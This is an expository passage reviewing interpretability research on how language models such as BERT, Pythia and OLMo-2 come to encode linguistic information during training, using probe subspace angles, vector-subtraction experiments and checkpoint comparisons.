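Two tasks' scores can rise at the same time even if the tasks use different information, so Müller-Eberstein and colleagues compared the probes themselves. In a linear probe, each label's column of weights is a direction in the encoder's vector space. Together the columns span a subspace, which is the part of the space the probe uses.

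For two probes with weight matrices θ_A and θ_B, the calculation has three steps:

1. Replace the columns of each matrix with perpendicular directions of length one that span the same subspace. Call the results Q_A and Q_B.
2. Multiply them: M = Q_Aᵀ Q_B.
3. Find the singular values σ of M, which measure how closely the best-matching directions align, and convert them into angles: angle = arccos(σ).

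An angle of 0° means that the directions coincide, and 90° means that they are perpendicular. In the simplest case, the encoder's vectors have two numbers and each probe uses one direction:

| Direction of probe A | Direction of probe B | M | Singular value | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 45° |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 90° |
| (1, 0) | (−3, 0) | −1 | 1 | 0° |

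In the last row, probe B's direction is longer and points the opposite way, but both probes' directions lie on the same line. Probes with more labels span more dimensions, so comparing them gives several angles.

The method needs linear probes because a probe with a hidden layer can use different directions for different inputs, so it has no single subspace to compare. The method compares only the learned weights, so the tasks don't have to share sentences. This is useful in a suite whose dependencies come from emails and sentiment labels from film reviews. SVCCA requires both networks to process the same text.

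Two probes can be compared by angle only if they use the same encoder or closely related checkpoints. When Müller-Eberstein and colleagues compared probes for the same task across random seeds, the angles were above 80° at every stage of training. The scores and average layers were similar, so the five encoders probably held similar information in different directions. The angles were smaller, about 60°, for models that shared a starting point but saw slightly different text.

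Within a training run, the subspaces moved a lot in the first 100 steps. The angle between subspaces at consecutive checkpoints was about 45° between steps 1,000 and 10,000, and fell to between 5° and 20° by the end. Some of the remaining movement may come from the probes, since training a new probe on the same vectors can give slightly different weights.

### Which tasks overlap

Word class and dependencies had very similar subspaces. Coreference was close to both, at least early in training. Entities overlapped with word class and semantic tags, but less with dependencies. Question answering and inference shared part of their subspaces, and sentiment later overlapped with them too. Topic was more distinct and overlapped mostly with entities and semantic tags.

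These patterns were already present in the untrained encoders. They became clearer between steps 10,000 and 100,000, then weakened as the tasks diverged. The study's abstract says related tasks share the most during the critical phase of learning, but in the detailed results, sharing peaked at the end of the steep rise or after it.

Overlap at step 0 must come from the words and their labels, because the encoder hasn't yet learned anything about language. "The" is nearly always a determiner, and its dependency relation is nearly always the one reserved for determiners. A part-of-speech probe and a dependency probe that both detect "the" will therefore use similar directions, whether or not the encoder is trained.

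The way the suite recasts its annotations also contributes to the overlap. Its coreference task involves detecting mentions rather than linking them, so the early overlap with word class is unsurprising. A probe that had to link mentions might use quite different directions. The inference and sentiment tasks repeat the same label across tokens, which could lead their probes to use whatever directions vary little from token to token.

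The number of labels can also affect the measured overlap. For two random subspaces, the average squared cosine of the angles equals the larger number of dimensions divided by the length of the vectors. With 768 numbers per vector, this corresponds to about 75° for probes with 51 and 36 dimensions, the label counts of word class and dependencies. For two two-dimensional probes, it is about 87°. The measured angles between seeds were above 80°, so the effect may be smaller than this calculation suggests. It also can't explain why overlap between the same two tasks changes during training.

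That change is the best evidence for shared linguistic information, because the labels, the number of labels and the recasting all stay the same. The later drop may occur because BERT stores the information for different tasks in increasingly separate directions, as Müller-Eberstein and colleagues believe. But each probe also learns its own mix of layers, and the mixes diverge in the same period, so two probes could use different directions merely because they draw on different layers. Repeating the comparison with every probe on the same single layer would distinguish between these explanations.

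Müller-Eberstein and colleagues suggest that training on several related tasks at once may work best early on, while the tasks' subspaces overlap. They describe their study as correlational and did not test this.

### Joint encoding of word classes and dependencies

*Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories* (Starace, Papakostas and colleagues, 2023) tests overlap by changing the vectors. It probes RoBERTa and its multilingual variant XLM-R for 17 word classes and 36 dependency relations. The word-class and dependency probes each have a hidden layer, and the dependency probe receives a word and its head, as in edge probing.

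For each category, they averaged the vectors of all words that the probe assigned to it. They then subtracted this average from the vectors of another category and measured how much the probe's accuracy fell. Subtracting random vectors had little effect. These are some of the results for RoBERTa in English:

| Average subtracted | Category tested | Relative change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary verbs | Verbs | −53% |
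| Verbs | Auxiliary verbs | −11% |
| Determiners | Nouns | −2% |
| Adverbs | Adverbial modifier (dependency) | −97% |
| Prepositions and similar words | Case marker (dependency) | −55% |
| Case marker (dependency) | Prepositions and similar words | −84% |

Starace and colleagues conclude that the model encodes related word classes and dependencies jointly, and that the two levels share information in both directions. But the largest effects involve categories that contain nearly the same words. Most adverbs are adverbial modifiers, and prepositions usually carry the case relation, so the overlap follows largely from the annotation scheme.

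The small effect of determiners on nouns is more informative because the two constantly occur together, yet this didn't make the noun probe depend on the determiner direction. Some effects also varied by language. In XLM-R, subtracting the pronoun average lowered accuracy on subjects by 56% in English but by only 5% in Italian and 2% in Greek.

The experiment doesn't delete information, because subtracting one fixed vector from every verb is reversible and a newly trained probe could adapt to it. The drop shows that the existing probe relied on that direction. The amnesic probing of Elazar and colleagues is stricter about removing information. The joint-encoding study also used only finished models, so it can't show whether the overlap was stronger earlier in training.

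### Fifty runs of Pythia

In PolyPythias, van der Wal and colleagues applied seven of the nine tasks to 50 runs of the left-to-right Pythia models. Each run lasted 143,000 steps and covered about 300 billion tokens. Macro-F1 and the codelength ratio began to improve around step 1,000 and were close to their final values by about step 10,000. The paper calls steps 10,000 to 100,000 the critical phase but also states that most learning happens before step 10,000, which the probe results support.

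Larger models scored higher on both syntactic and semantic tasks, but size affected codelength mainly on semantic tasks. The final codelength ratios for word class, dependencies and coreference were similar at all sizes, while the two models with more than 100 million parameters had ratios 5 to 10 points lower on tasks such as entities and sentiment. Entities were also slow to improve in BERT. Both results would follow if recognising names depends on storing many individual words, which takes more training and capacity than learning a small set of function words.

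The smallest models' F1 scores became less stable after step 10,000, and some later changes lowered the scores of the 14-million-parameter model. Gjinika, Arici and colleagues, in *An Analysis on How Pre-Trained Language Models Learn Different Aspects* (2024), found a similar decline with sentence-level probes on one run each of three Pythia models. Most gains came before 41 billion tokens, but after about 150 to 180 billion, the last layer became less informative in the models with 70 and 160 million parameters, though not in the one with 410 million. Probing only the last layer of a small, fully trained model may therefore miss information that was readable there earlier in training.

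Subspace angles between successive Pythia checkpoints rose until about step 1,000, stayed high until step 10,000 and then fell to around 20°. The angles roughly followed the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. The curves for different model sizes were almost identical, with average correlations of 0.99 for F1, 0.98 for the codelength ratio and 0.94 for the angles. These correlations combine all seven tasks, so stable differences between tasks also raise them, and the curves for individual tasks may match less closely.

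Results were also similar across seeds, apart from two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters. Van der Wal and colleagues identified these outliers without the linguistic probes, using sudden jumps in the training loss and low accuracy on multiple-choice and word-prediction tests. They also fitted a statistical model to properties of the weights, such as their average size, to sort each run into a sequence of states. Stable runs passed through the states in order, while the outliers returned to earlier ones. The outliers diverged before their accuracy dropped, but predicting final accuracy reliably required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

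### What BERT and Pythia have in common

The steep phase ends at about the same training step in BERT and Pythia, but the two models have processed very different amounts of text by then. The RoBERTa study used a different milestone, 97% of the best average score, and its token count here is estimated from the size of its training data.

| Encoder | Steps at the milestone | Tokens | Share of training |
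|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 10,000 | 133 million | 0.5% |
| Pythia | 10,000 | about 20 billion | 7% |
| RoBERTa | 200,000 | about 25 billion | 20% |

By step 10,000, Pythia had seen about 150 times as much text as BERT. It had already seen about 2 billion tokens by step 1,000, when its probe scores were starting to rise. When the scores rise therefore seems to depend more on the number of updates than on the amount of text, although the two models also differ in size, data, training objective and learning rate. Percentages of total training are a poor basis for comparison because they depend on how long training continued after the scores levelled off.

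The Pythia results show that early learning of word class and dependencies isn't specific to BERT or to training a model to predict hidden words. Van der Wal and colleagues didn't test inference or question answering, so their results can't confirm BERT's late gains on those tasks. They also measured angles only between checkpoints for the same task, not between tasks, so the evidence on how overlap between levels changes during training comes from BERT alone.

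### Checkpoints of larger models

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues tried their probes on some larger models, but scores had already converged at the earliest available checkpoints. Newer releases include earlier checkpoints. Reblitz-Richardson (*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, 2026) probed 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, an openly released model with a billion parameters, taken every 1,000 steps up to step 36,000. The probes classified whole sentences by their average vector, using pairs of sentences that differ in a few words.

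| Contrast | Example | Readable from |
|---|---|---|
| Morally loaded word | *betrayed* / *greeted* | step 1,000 |
| Sentiment | *excellent food* / *terrible food* | step 2,000 |
| Moral meaning in context | lying to *protect* / to *humiliate* someone | step 5,000 |
| Grammaticality | *handed the finished report* / *handed finished the report* | step 6,000 |

Here sentiment appears before syntax, the reverse of the usual order. Differences between the tasks explain much of this. A single word reveals the sentiment, but the two versions of the grammatical example contain the same words, and averaging the vectors hides their order. Reblitz-Richardson also attributes the timing to how easily individual words reveal the answer. Word class, the earliest level in most token-level studies, can also be largely predicted from words alone.

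Accuracy on the morally loaded words reached about 95% by step 4,000 and then hardly changed. To detect later changes, Reblitz-Richardson added random noise to the vectors and recorded how much noise brought a probe's accuracy below 60%. Deeper layers seemed to become much more robust, but their vectors were about eight times as large, so the same noise disturbed them less. Scaling the noise to the size of each layer's vectors removed most of the difference between layers and most of the apparent change after accuracy levelled off.

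*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) examined how ten checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 represent questions about people in a text. After 5 billion tokens, the vectors for these questions depended on the people's names. Still early in training, they came to depend instead on the order in which the text mentions the people, before the model could use that order to find the right fact. How this information was distributed across layers settled only late in training, as did the layer order of the nine tasks in BERT.

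Studies that cover many large models often sample training too sparsely to capture the first phase. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compares the order in which abilities emerge in models with up to 13 billion parameters, using checkpoints roughly 20 billion tokens apart. In the small Pythia models, the whole steep phase fits into one such interval. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses much denser early checkpoints for Pythia, including steps 1, 2 and 4, but its first checkpoint for OLMo-2 7B is at step 1,000.
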